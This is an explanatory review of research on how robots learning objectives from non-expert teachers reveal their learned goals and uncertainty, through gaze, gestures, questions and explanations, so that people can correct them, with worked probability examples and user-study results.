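# How robots show what they have learned so that people can correct them

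## How robots learn objectives and why teachers cannot see them

Robots can learn tasks from people who have no training in robotics. The person, here called the teacher, shows the robot what to do, corrects its movements or judges its attempts. The robot uses this input to infer an objective, a rule for what counts as doing the task well, and applies it in situations the teacher never showed. The objective exists only as numbers in the robot's software, so the teacher has to guess from the robot's movements what it has learned and what still needs correcting. Researchers in human-robot interaction have tried to help by having the robot reveal more about what it has learned, through gaze, questions, exaggerated motion, touch, chosen examples, previews or spoken explanations. They call this transparency when the robot reveals the information in a form the teacher can use.

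### The coffee cup and the laptop

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a teacher who guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. It is hard to control everything at once, so the arm sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. When the robot later does the task alone, it keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. It could not tell from the demonstrations whether the distance was unimportant or the teacher had not attended to it.

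Some vocabulary makes the problem exact. A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses an action in each situation. A feature is a measurable aspect of behavior that may matter to the task, such as the tilt of the cup or its distance from the laptop. A reward function scores behavior, and much of this research writes it as a weighted sum of features:

R = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is the list of feature values and θ is the list of weights. The reward of a trajectory, the path from start to finish, is the sum of the rewards of the states along it. Given the weights, the robot computes a policy that collects as much reward as it can. A large weight on distance from the laptop produces a wide detour, and with a weight of zero, the other features alone determine the arm's path. The robot's learned objective is its current estimate of θ.

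Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the inference of a reward function from observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. The inference needs an assumption about how a teacher's behavior relates to what the teacher wants, since nobody demonstrates perfectly. The usual one is the noisily rational model, in which better trajectories are more likely but worse ones remain possible:

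P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β R)

The number β sets how reliably the teacher favors the higher reward. For example, two trajectories might both keep the cup upright, but the one far from the laptop has a reward of 2 and the one close to it has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the odds are e² to e¹, so the teacher shows the far trajectory about 73% of the time. With β = 0, the teacher picks at random, and with β = 5, the teacher shows the far trajectory more than 99% of the time.

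IRL reverses this calculation to infer rewards from demonstrations. Suppose the robot starts by giving equal probability to two hypotheses. In the first, the laptop matters and the rewards are those above. In the second, the laptop does not matter, so both trajectories have the same reward and each has a 50% chance of being demonstrated. One far demonstration raises the robot's belief that the laptop matters from 50% to 59%. Two far and two close demonstrations would instead lower it from 50% to 38%. The robot infers from the mixed demonstrations that the teacher probably does not care about the laptop, which is reasonable only if the teacher was paying attention to it.

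Merker and colleagues separate the two possibilities by giving each feature its own β, a measure of how much care the teacher took with it. The likelihood of a demonstration then depends on the product of β and θ for the laptop, which is near zero if either β or θ is. If the teacher remains equally inattentive, more demonstrations do not resolve the ambiguity, so some robots look for features the teacher may have neglected and ask about them.

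### Other inputs, and robots without a reward function

A robot can learn from several kinds of input, including demonstrations, corrections and preferences. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, describes the weaknesses of each. A demonstration is concrete, but it covers few situations and the teacher must be able to perform the task. A correction, such as a push on the moving arm, is efficient for small adjustments, but the teacher must identify the error. In the coffee task of *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023), a correction that moves the arm farther from the laptop raises the weight the robot gives that distance. A preference, in which the teacher picks the better of two trajectories, requires no skill at moving a robot, but it provides little information when the trajectories are similar and does not establish that either is good.

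Many current robots have no explicit reward function. Instead, they learn a neural policy, a network that maps what the robot senses directly to actions, usually by imitating recorded demonstrations. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a short sequence of movements that suits the current scene. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions, typically building on a model already trained on images and text. Baraka and colleagues warn that the pursuit of general-purpose robots trained on massive datasets is displacing work on robots that learn by interacting with a teacher.

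This change leaves no weights for people to read, but a neural policy can still yield other information. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) includes a case study in which a robot trained several networks on the same teacher's input. The robot averaged the networks' outputs to get its next waypoint, and wide disagreement among them showed where it was unsure. Neither the average nor the disagreement identifies an objective.

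### A loop with five steps

Teaching a robot is a cycle, and the teacher's view of the robot is part of it:

1. The teacher gives input.
2. The robot updates its learned objective or policy.
3. The robot reveals something, if only by moving.
4. The teacher revises a mental model, that is, a set of beliefs about the robot's objective, abilities and likely behavior.
5. The teacher corrects the robot, or decides that it needs no more correction.

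Problems can start with the demonstrations. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) lists incorrect demonstrations and ambiguous ones, like those in the laptop case. Incorrect demonstrations may come from poor skill at operating the robot or from a slip, such as forgetting midway which object to use. The teacher's physical limits can also make a demonstration ambiguous. If a teacher tilts the cup while guiding a heavy arm, the tilt may be deliberate or just the best the teacher could manage. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) notes that learning methods often ignore such limits and assume the teacher could have given any demonstration the robot can execute. A robot using such a method can mistake a tilt the teacher couldn't avoid for a preference.

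A robot can also learn the wrong thing from a good correction. When a teacher pushes the arm, a common method compares the features of the corrected and planned trajectories and shifts each feature's weight according to the difference. A push meant to bring the cup closer to the table may also rotate it, and the robot then learns something about orientation that the teacher did not intend. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reduces the problem by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most, assuming that the teacher means to fix one thing at a time. This helps only if the robot has the relevant feature. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), people pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, but the robot's features could not explain such a push. The robot changed its weight on distance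 from the table instead, and its motion began to oscillate. A second version of the robot estimated β separately for each push. It gave a low value to pushes its features explained poorly, so it mostly left the weight alone. This keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it still does not learn to keep the cup upright. The teacher sees a robot that hardly responds and cannot tell that a missing feature is the reason.

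### What a robot can reveal

A robot can give its teacher four kinds of information. The cup-carrying robot could disclose its objective, in which keeping the cup upright counts for a lot and distance from the laptop for almost nothing. It could disclose its uncertainty, such as that the weight on distance from the laptop might be high or low. It could show the path it is about to take. After a spill, it could give the cause, for instance that the cup slipped in the gripper.

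One kind of information about a robot is a poor substitute for another. A robot may plan a path far from the laptop because it values the distance, or because its shortest route happens to lie on that side of the table. A teacher who approves the plan has therefore learned little about what the robot will do once someone moves the laptop. The robot's uncertainty indicates where more teaching would help, but a robot can also be confident and wrong. If the cup spilled because it slipped, a new demonstration of the route would correct an objective that had nothing to do with the spill.

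Habibian and colleagues divide the ways a robot can show what it has learned into implicit and explicit communication. Implicit communication is a by-product of teaching. The teacher watches the robot's attempts, notices which pairs of trajectories it offers for comparison, or feels the arm resist a push. In explicit communication, software extracts a signal meant for a person, such as a decision tree, a set of critical states in which a wrong action would have serious consequences, or a sentence giving the reason for an action. The review covers signals delivered through screens, augmented-reality headsets, lights, projections, gaze and gesture, speech, tones, vibrating wristbands and inflatable sleeves around the robot's arm. It recommends matching the medium to the information. A picture suits a continuous signal such as a planned trajectory, while a squeeze or a beep suits an occasional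 one, such as an alert that the robot is unsure.

A robot's displays may have little to do with what it has learned. In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) examined 20 papers on robot teaching and compared when each robot's model updated with when a teacher would have thought it did. In several of the studies the model never updated, but scripted gaze and responsive behavior still led teachers to exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. A robot may also update continuously while the teacher notices nothing until its behavior has changed a lot. Dallas et al. inferred what teachers perceived from how each study displayed its updates, so their analysis is better evidence that such mismatches occur than of how common they are.

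### What teachers conclude, and what they correct

When teachers have little evidence of what a robot has learned, they tend to assume that learning is going well. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), 8 of 11 people who taught a robot the Hokey Pokey said they had thought it understood the moves fairly well until it made its first mistake. Watching the robot perform does not reliably show teachers what it has not learned. When Merker and colleagues had 12 people watch a rollout, a run of the robot's current policy from start to finish, they frequently misidentified the feature that the robot had failed to learn.

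The case study by Habibian and colleagues shows how such a misreading can lead to a wrong correction. Twelve people taught a partly trained arm to assemble a chair, intervening whenever they chose. In one condition they could judge only from the arm's motion, and they misjudged which chair leg it was working on 35% of the time. In one case, the arm was reaching for the left-most leg when the participant "corrected" it toward the right-most. The other two conditions displayed the next waypoint and the robot's confidence, either on a monitor or through an augmented-reality headset with a wristband that squeezed when the robot was unsure. With either display, participants always corrected the subtask the robot was attempting, and the robot afterwards placed the parts more accurately. The headset and wristband gave the smallest errors, but participants gave the monitor the highest preference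 ratings, partly because the headset was heavy. They also reported more trust in the robot with the monitor than with no display, though this does not show whether they trusted it to the right degree. The study is small, but it gives good reason to think that people can use displays of a robot's plan and uncertainty to direct their corrections. It did not test whether they understood the robot's objective well enough to predict what the robot would do in a different task.

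People can teach a robot better without feeling that they understand it better. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), Richter, Wersing and Vollmer had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle by placing tokens in front of it. Each person also typed what they meant to teach, which the robot could not read. People who received feedback comparing this intention with what the robot had learned scored an average of 10.5 out of 13. Those told only whether the robot had learned something averaged 9.5, and those given no feedback averaged 8.9. The difference between the two feedback groups was barely significant on a one-sided test. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, all three groups answered close to 2 on a scale of 5, and the group with the highest teaching score gave the lowest rating.

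Teachers also use their own judgment about when to correct a robot. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. People responded when the behavior conflicted with their own idea of the task or the robot, whatever the robot's internal state. By that logic, an arm that clears the laptop by luck will prompt no correction. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, likewise note that the decision to intervene does not always match the robot's success or failure. They worked with 876 corrections from 120 people, and they caution that a correction shows only that the teacher prefers the new path to the one it replaced. The new path may be just an acceptable recovery from a bad position, and a robot that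 treats it as ideal will learn too much from it.

Finally, the teacher must decide when to stop. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* defines undemonstrated states as relevant situations that the robot still cannot handle after the teacher has given every demonstration they think it needs. The teacher of the cup-carrying robot might stop after a few successful runs with the laptop at the far edge of the table, and the robot's weight on distance to the laptop would stay wrong until someone put the laptop in the way.

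## Gaze, gestures and questions in early teachable robots

In the mid-2000s, researchers at the MIT Media Lab began to treat what the teacher can see of a robot as part of the learning problem. Thomaz and Breazeal argued in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that people will teach machines much as they teach each other, and that learning algorithms should suit that kind of exchange. A good teacher watches the learner, guesses what is still unclear and adjusts the lesson. A robot that shows where it is unsure makes this easier and should get more useful teaching.

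### Sophie's Kitchen

To study the exchange, Thomaz and Breazeal built a computer game in which people train a simulated agent, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt. Sophie learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions and estimates how much total future reward each action will bring in each situation. These estimates are called Q-values. The player uses the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1.

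The first study had 18 players, who could also attach a reward to a particular object. The instructions described rewards as feedback on what Sophie had done, but 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, apparently to tell Sophie what to pick up next. The algorithm treated these hints as feedback on past actions. Players also changed their teaching as they formed ideas about the learner. They gave more rewards once they decided that rewards were helping, and many stopped using object rewards when these seemed to have no effect.

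Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a separate guidance channel. Players could right-click an object to direct Sophie's attention to it, and Sophie chose its next action from those involving that object. Thomaz (2006) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, that non-experts who could give guidance needed 48.8% fewer attempts and 54.9% fewer actions to teach the task than those who could only give rewards. The gain came from giving people a better way to instruct Sophie, as Sophie revealed no more about itself than before.

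The gaze condition kept the guidance channel and changed what Sophie showed:

1. Before acting, Sophie finds the actions whose Q-values are within a small margin of the highest.
2. It turns to the object that each of these actions involves and looks at it for one second.
3. If the player clicks on an object, Sophie picks at random among the actions involving it. Otherwise, Sophie chooses for itself, favoring higher Q-values.
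4. Sophie acts, the player may give a reward, and Sophie updates its estimate.

When one action is clearly best, Sophie glances at one object and moves on. When several actions seem equally good, it looks at each object in turn. The player can see the options and tell from the length of the pause how unsure Sophie is.

More than 75 people played on the web, some with the gaze and some without. With the gaze, the share of players' guidance given when Sophie had four or five candidate actions rose from 15% to 21%, and the share given when she had one or two fell from 64% to 52%. Thomaz concludes that players matched their help to Sophie's needs. However, the version with gaze also made Sophie wait longer when she was uncertain and act sooner when she was confident, while the version without it kept the wait constant. Players may have given more guidance at uncertain moments partly because they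 had more time to click. The comparison also measured only when people gave guidance, so it does not establish that the gaze made Sophie learn faster.

Thomaz tried a wider set of signals on Leonardo, a robot with an expressive face. Eighteen people taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half of them, Leonardo looked at the button the person pointed to, looked back at the person once it had registered the name, and shrugged when it failed to understand. For the other half, it mostly looked straight ahead. People checked what the unexpressive robot knew more often, asking it to point to a button an average of 6.9 times, compared with 1.4 for the expressive robot. They took 176 seconds to finish with the unexpressive robot and 105 with the expressive one, a difference just short of statistical significance. In sessions with at least two errors, the times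 were 293 and 112 seconds, though each group included few of these sessions.

The videos suggest why the signals helped. If someone meant to name the blue button but saw Leonardo still looking at the red one, they quickly pointed to the red one and named that instead, catching the error before the robot learned from it. But Leonardo mainly revealed which object it was attending to, which is much easier to show than an objective.

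### Questions in gesture

The teacher has to work out from a robot's gaze what help it needs. In active learning, the robot asks for help by choosing examples and asking the teacher to label them. Ordinarily, the teacher chooses the examples too. The robot's questions also reveal something about what it does not yet know.

In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) had people teach Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, arms and colored lights in its ears, to recognize pairs of paper shapes. A "snowman", for example, was a small circle above a large one. Simon kept a list of every definition that fit the examples so far. If the only example of a concept is a single small red circle, the concept could be red things, small things, circles or any combination of these, seven definitions in all. If the teacher then says that a small green circle is not an example,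 the three definitions that do not require red drop out. Simon asked about the pairs on which its remaining definitions disagreed most.

Simon could not yet speak, so it asked questions by pointing at the top or bottom shape, looking toward a group of shapes on the table and lighting its ears in a color. When it pointed at the bottom shape and looked at the small circles while its ears were red, it was asking, "Can we put the small red circle here?" Simon also shrugged when a teacher tested it on a pair it was unsure about.

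Of the nine people in the pilot, seven saw these gestures, and five of those seven did not recognize them as questions. Some thought Simon was pointing out a relevant shape, or that its red ears meant it was angry.

| What the teacher saw | People | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures, understood as questions | 2 | 93.8% | 20.3 minutes |
| No questions or shrugs | 2 | 79.5% | 24.6 minutes |
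| Gestures, misread | 5 | 70.8% | 31.9 minutes |

Teachers who understood the questions were about 75% more efficient, measured as accuracy per minute, than those who misread them. Even teachers who saw no questions were about 25% more efficient than those who misread them. About 30% of the examples from teachers who misread the gestures gave Simon no new information, compared with 16% from teachers who saw none. Chao and colleagues suggest that ambiguous gestures discouraged people from working through the shapes systematically, because Simon seemed to be keeping track for them.

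None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers also grouped people afterwards by whether they had understood the signal, so the two who understood it may have been better teachers anyway. The evidence is stronger that most people misread the signal, which shows that a robot can display its uncertainty accurately and still mislead its teacher.

Both people who understood the questions were uneasy about the balance of the interaction. One let Simon lead and stopped keeping track of what it knew, but when the questions ended, became "skeptical" and ran many tests. The other thought Simon's questions were inefficient and wanted to "disobey" them, but sometimes gave in out of "pity". The teachers who got no questions wished that Simon would ask something, or that they could ask Simon what it did not understand.

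### When to ask

These complaints led to a larger study of when a robot should ask. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, gave Simon a voice, so that it could say "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" Each of 24 people taught it four concepts, one with no questions and one under each of three rules:

- **Every turn:** Simon asked a question after every example the teacher labeled.
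- **Under certain conditions:** Simon asked only if the last example had taught it nothing, or if it could already classify more than 80% of the possible pairs.
- **On request:** Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

Without questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught Simon exactly the right concept. Simon learned more accurately and from fewer examples under all three rules for asking questions, with no significant difference among them. But everyone taught without questions first, so practice may explain some of the gain. Each rule was also used with only one concept, and some people found certain concepts more intuitive than others.

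The questions also affected how well people judged Simon's progress. People overestimated what Simon had learned when it asked no questions, an error that leads teachers to stop too early. When it did ask questions, their estimates were more accurate but too low, and they kept teaching after Simon had finished learning, so the questions did not save a significant amount of time. The questions showed teachers what Simon still had to learn, but Simon had no clear way to show that it had learned everything.

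People liked the robot, Simon, better when it asked questions. Given a choice between requesting questions and letting Simon decide when to ask them, two-thirds preferred to request them. The rest preferred to let Simon decide because this took less effort and felt more balanced. When Simon asked a question on every turn, some people felt bombarded, but the average rating of control was roughly equal, at 4.46 on a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon had complete control).

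People answered a smaller share of Simon's questions when it asked fewer of them, contrary to what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. Simon could request only one change of shape at a time, so it sometimes had to ask for an uninformative pair before it could request a useful one. Such questions were more common under the two rules that limited its questions, and they made up most of the questions people declined under the conditional rule. Some people first tested Simon on the pair it had requested and found that it already knew the answer.

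Simon's task was also unusually favorable to questions. Every concept was an exact combination of visible attributes, and the right definition was always among those Simon was considering, so enough correct answers would always lead Simon to it. A robot carrying coffee has to learn how much weight to give its distance from the laptop relative to everything else, and it may have no feature for that distance. The Simon studies do not show that questions work as well in that case.

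### What to ask

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) distinguished three kinds of query a robot can make. In a label query, the robot performs the task and asks whether it did so correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a situation and asks the teacher to show what to do. In a feature query, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters or what values it may take. For example, the cup-carrying robot could ask, "Does it matter how close I pass to the laptop?"

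In a first study of what people ask, twelve people watched videos of unfamiliar tasks, such as moving a block in a way that resembled salting food, and questioned an experimenter about them before trying the tasks themselves. Each person asked roughly 41 questions. Feature queries made up 82%, label queries 14% and demonstration queries 4%. People often used objects or gestures to make a feature clear, for instance by holding a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can do the same with features that are hard to put into words, such as the angle of its wrist.

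In a second experiment, 18 people guided Simon's arm through three pouring and salting tasks and answered two of its questions about each.

| Query | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer | Ranked smartest | Ranked easiest to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 people | 10 people |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 people | 3 people |
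| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 people | 5 people |

The preference for feature queries as the smartest was significant, but the differences in ease were not. The average answer time for feature queries falls to 4.1 seconds when it excludes a few people who did not understand the question at first.

Quick answers can leave out conditions that the robot needs. One person said yes to a way of pouring cereal, then wrote in the survey that it would work only with a full box. The robot would have learned a rule that fails as the box empties. Cakmak and Thomaz wrote Simon's questions in advance and did not commit to a learning method. Their experiment therefore shows how people received each kind of query, but not which kind would have taught Simon the most.

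### Gaze that predicts the teacher's next move

Questions take time and some control away from the teacher. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) returned to gaze, which can show what a robot has learned while the teacher keeps the lead. Sophie's gaze had shown what the agent itself might do next, but a robot that learns from demonstrations is mostly watching, so Huang and colleagues had it look where it expected the teacher to act.

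The task was to sort objects into bins. The robot keeps a belief b(θ), the probability it gives to each possible set of reward weights θ. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot calculates how likely each bin is:

P(bin | object) = Σ P(bin | object, θ) · b(θ)

The sum runs over all the sets of weights. The robot turns its head toward the most likely bin, and turns faster when that bin's probability is higher. For example, it might give 70% probability to the rule "use the closest bin" and 30% to "use the bin of the same shape". If the rules point to different bins and the teacher follows the true rule without error, the robot turns toward the closest bin at 70% of its top speed. If the teacher then uses the other bin, they have seen the robot's mistake and know what kind of example to give next.

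In an online version, 87 people taught a virtual character that moved to its predicted bin and announced its guess. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the closest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. The benefit depended on what was wrong with the learner:

- If it started with a strong bias toward the closest bin, people who saw its guesses gave more outer-ring examples, and it learned better.
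- If it started with no bias, the guesses helped people judge what it knew but did not improve its learning.
- If it had no feature for shape, it could not learn the outer-ring rule. People who saw its guesses kept trying to teach the rule for longer, and its performance got worse, but they ended with a more accurate view of what it could do.

Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice could have contributed to the improvement. But practice alone would probably have helped with the unbiased learner too, and there was no improvement there. Feedback is especially useful when the robot is missing a feature, because the teacher otherwise has little way to tell that more teaching won't help.

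Huang and colleagues then tested actual gaze with 17 students and a PR2, a two-armed research robot, without explaining what the gaze meant. The robot started with the bias toward the closest bin. Nine students realized that its gaze reflected its current model of the sorting rule. They gave more outer-ring examples and the robot learned better, although their estimates of its knowledge improved only for the inner-ring rule. The other eight thought the robot was watching the object or nodding, and the gaze had none of these effects for them. Almost nobody noticed the changes in speed meant to show confidence. As with Simon's gestures, the signal helped only the people who worked out what it meant. A sentence of explanation beforehand might have helped the rest.

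### Showing that learning is happening

A reinforcement learner poses another problem for teachers, because it can be learning a great deal while its behavior still looks hopeless. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) reviewed 816 statements people had made about learning agents and found many like "The robot is not learning here at all". They proposed a signal called Insight, which a robot could express as something like a human "Aha!" moment.

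The signal comes from the temporal-difference error, the gap between the reward an agent predicted and its revised estimate one step later:

δ = r + γ Q(next state, next action) − Q(state, action)

Here r is the reward just received and γ, slightly below 1, discounts future reward. Suppose a cleaning robot estimates the value of a step at 0.2, and the step brings no reward but leads to a position where the next action is worth 0.8. With γ = 0.95, the error is 0 + 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.56, so the robot raises its estimate for that step. Insight is the average size of the error over the last few steps, ignoring its sign.

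Hilpert and colleagues tested the signal only in simulation, with a robot that cleaned dirt and avoided vases on an 8-by-8 grid. Insight peaked before the robot began to collect more reward and faded as the robot's estimates settled. It stayed high around the vases, which the robot hit too rarely for its estimates to adjust. The signal therefore tracks changes in the robot's estimates that its behavior does not yet show. No one has tested whether human teachers would understand the signal or teach differently because of it.

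Even a teacher who understood Insight would learn only how much the robot's estimates were changing. A robot learning from a mistaken reward could produce the same "Aha!" as one learning the task correctly.

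## Questions and explanations that expose gaps in the learned objective

A teacher can understand a robot's question and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that is learning to put away dishes. The teacher wants it to stack the dishes and to carry them close to the table, so that they won't break if they fall. From earlier answers, the robot has learned where to stack the dishes, but it does not yet know how high to carry them. It shows the teacher two trajectories and asks which is better. One stays low and ends at the stack, while the other stays high and never stacks the dishes. Because the heights differ so much, the robot learns a lot from the answer. But after seeing the second trajectory, the teacher is likely to think the robot hasn't learned to stack the dishes.

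This question is informative, meaning its answer should greatly reduce the robot's uncertainty. A revealing question instead shows the teacher what the robot has and has not learned. In the dish task, a revealing question would compare two trajectories that both stack the dishes and differ only in carrying height. But a purely revealing question can be useless to the robot. If one trajectory starts low and rises while the other starts high and descends, the teacher can see that the robot is unsure about height, but the robot learns nothing from the answer because both trajectories have the same average height. A good compromise is to show two trajectories that stack the dishes, one that stays low throughout and one that starts high and comes down at the end.

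### Predicting what the teacher will conclude

To find such compromises automatically, the robot has to predict what the teacher will conclude from a question. Habibian and colleagues first summarize what the robot has learned by the behavior it would produce. The robot draws many reward functions from its current belief, finds the best trajectory for each, and records the average μ and standard deviation σ of every feature across these trajectories in a summary, z. For the dish robot, distance from the stack might have an average and standard deviation of 0, because the robot always stacks correctly. Height might have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

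The model assumes that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the averages and standard deviations of the features across the trajectories in question Q. The closer they are to z, the more likely a robot with summary z is to ask Q. The teacher infers the z that best explains the last few questions.

For example, suppose the robot can stack and is unsure only about height, as above, but the teacher thinks it equally likely that the robot is unsure about both features, with an average and standard deviation of 0.5 for each. The robot then shows one trajectory that scores 0 on both features and one that scores 1 on both. This pair exactly matches a robot that is unsure about both, so the exponential is e⁰ = 1. For a robot that can stack, the squared differences add up to 0.54 and the exponential is about 0.58.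 With these values as the likelihoods, the teacher's belief that the robot can stack falls from 50% to 37% after one such question and to 17% after three.

The robot scores each possible question by adding two terms and asks the one with the highest score:

score(Q) = I(θ; answer | Q) + λ · b(z*)

The first term is the information the robot expects to gain about the reward weights θ. The second is the probability that the teacher, after seeing the question, would assign to z*, the true summary of what the robot has learned. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. With λ = 0, the robot chooses questions only for the information it expects to gain. With any higher value, its questions reveal more about what it has learned as teaching goes on, because the first term shrinks toward zero as the robot has less left to learn. This gives the robot a way to show that it has finished learning,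 which Simon lacked.

### Whether revealing questions help

Habibian and colleagues first checked that people can tell from such questions what a robot has learned. In an online survey, 50 people watched an arm ask purely revealing questions about its height, its distance from a ball and whether it ended above a bowl. After each set of three questions, they rated how well the robot understood each preference, and they correctly gave lower ratings for the preferences it had not learned. Another 50 people judged the robot's understanding about equally well whether each question revealed one preference or all of them, though with only three preferences they had little to keep track of.

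The researchers then used a real robot arm to compare questions chosen by the combined score with questions chosen only for how informative they were. Ten people taught the arm three tasks, answering eight questions each time. They found the combined score's questions easier to answer and more revealing, but noticed no significant difference in the behavior the arm finally learned from the two kinds of questions.

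A second study tested whether ten new people could use what the questions revealed. In one task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it, but the researchers secretly prevented it from learning which cup. People who answered informative questions rated its knowledge of all three as middling. With the combined questions, they recognized that it had learned the shelf and the distance but not the cup.

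In the other task, stacking dishes, people could stop teaching and deploy the robot whenever they thought it was ready. The robot had usually learned enough after two to four questions. With informative questions, people never became confident and answered all 12. With the combined questions, they deployed it after about six. This is stronger evidence than a rating of clarity because it shows that people made a better decision.

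But the robot in the stacking task could learn what people wanted, so the study did not test whether revealing questions would hinder a robot that had become sure of something wrong. If the dish robot were confident about the wrong place to stack, both trajectories in a revealing question would end there. The teacher could see the mistake but could not correct it by choosing either trajectory.

Some participants also did not know which part of a question to focus on when, for example, one trajectory was better on height and the other on stacking. A robot can avoid this problem by naming the feature it is uncertain about.

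### Detecting what the teacher neglected

Before it can name a feature, the robot has to work out which one the teacher neglected. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, which Merker and colleagues developed for the case of the coffee cup and the laptop, does this with demonstrations. Each feature has its own β for the care the teacher took with it:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

The robot cannot observe β, but neglect leaves a trace. A teacher who carefully controls a feature produces similar values of it in every demonstration, while a neglected feature tends to vary widely. The method uses this trace as follows:

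1. The robot asks a language model which features a typical person would consider necessary to the task. In simulations of the coffee task, this filtered out the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.
2. It computes the variance of each remaining feature across the demonstrations.
3. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, since some features naturally vary more than others. To build these in advance, the researchers simulated demonstrators who optimized every possible combination of features. One distribution shows how much a feature varies when demonstrators control it, and the other how much it varies when they ignore it.
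4. It calculates the probability of every possible set of neglected features and picks the most likely set.
5. It tells the teacher which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
6. It learns the reward weights again from the old and new demonstrations together, giving each set a different β for each feature.

The fourth step is an application of Bayes' rule:

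P(neglected set | variances) ∝ P(neglected set) × ∏ P(variance of feature i | neglected or controlled)

Suppose the cup's uprightness barely varies across the demonstrations while its distance from the laptop varies widely. For each feature, the robot starts with even odds that the teacher neglected it. The wide spread in distance has a likelihood of 0.6 if the teacher neglected the distance and 0.1 if the teacher controlled it, so the probability of neglect is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. For uprightness, the likelihoods might be 0.05 and 0.7, which makes the probability of neglect about 0.07. If the two features are independent, the probability that the teacher neglected only the distance from the laptop is 0.86 × 0.93, or about 80%, so the robot asks only about that distance.

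A teacher with no preference about the laptop would produce the same wide spread, so the robot says, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks the teacher to demonstrate the task again, focusing on that distance.

The teacher now attends to different things, so the robot has to interpret the new demonstrations differently:

| Demonstrations | β for uprightness | β for distance from the laptop |
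|---|---|---|
| Before the question | High | Low |
| After the question | Low | High |

The robot looks for a single set of reward weights that fits both rows. It learns about uprightness mainly from the old demonstrations and about the laptop mainly from the new ones. If it used the same β throughout and a teacher tilted the cup while concentrating on the laptop, the robot could wrongly infer that tilting is fine.

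### What the explanation changed

Merker and colleagues tested the method with 12 people and a real arm. The experimenters told everyone that the cup should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each person then gave three new demonstrations for each of two robots, one that had not learned about the laptop and one that had not learned about the person. They did this under three conditions, in which the robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first performed a rollout so that people could see its mistakes, or named the feature it was unsure about.

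The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the reward of the trajectories the robot chose. Reward rose by 0.021 in the explanation condition, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after a rollout. Explanations were significantly better than either alternative, though all of these changes are small on a scale where 1 is the full range of available rewards.

However, this comparison combined two differences. The robot applied separate β values to old and new demonstrations only in the explanation condition, because only there did it have grounds to assume what people had attended to. A second analysis learned from the explanation condition's demonstrations without that adjustment:

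| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Separate β values | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Showed a rollout | No | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | No | −0.017 |
| Named the feature | Yes | +0.021 |

With equal weighting, demonstrations that followed an explanation were no more useful than the others. When the researchers applied the adjustment in every condition, the differences among conditions were no longer significant, although explanations still did slightly better. The measured gain therefore came mostly from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. The explanation gives the robot a reason to interpret them that way, but the study does not show that explanations lead people to give better demonstrations.

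The explanations changed what people demonstrated. Most people who received them reported emphasizing the named feature, and they controlled the other features less. When the robot named distance from the person, distance from the laptop varied 3.4 times as much among participants as without guidance, and uprightness varied 1.9 times as much.

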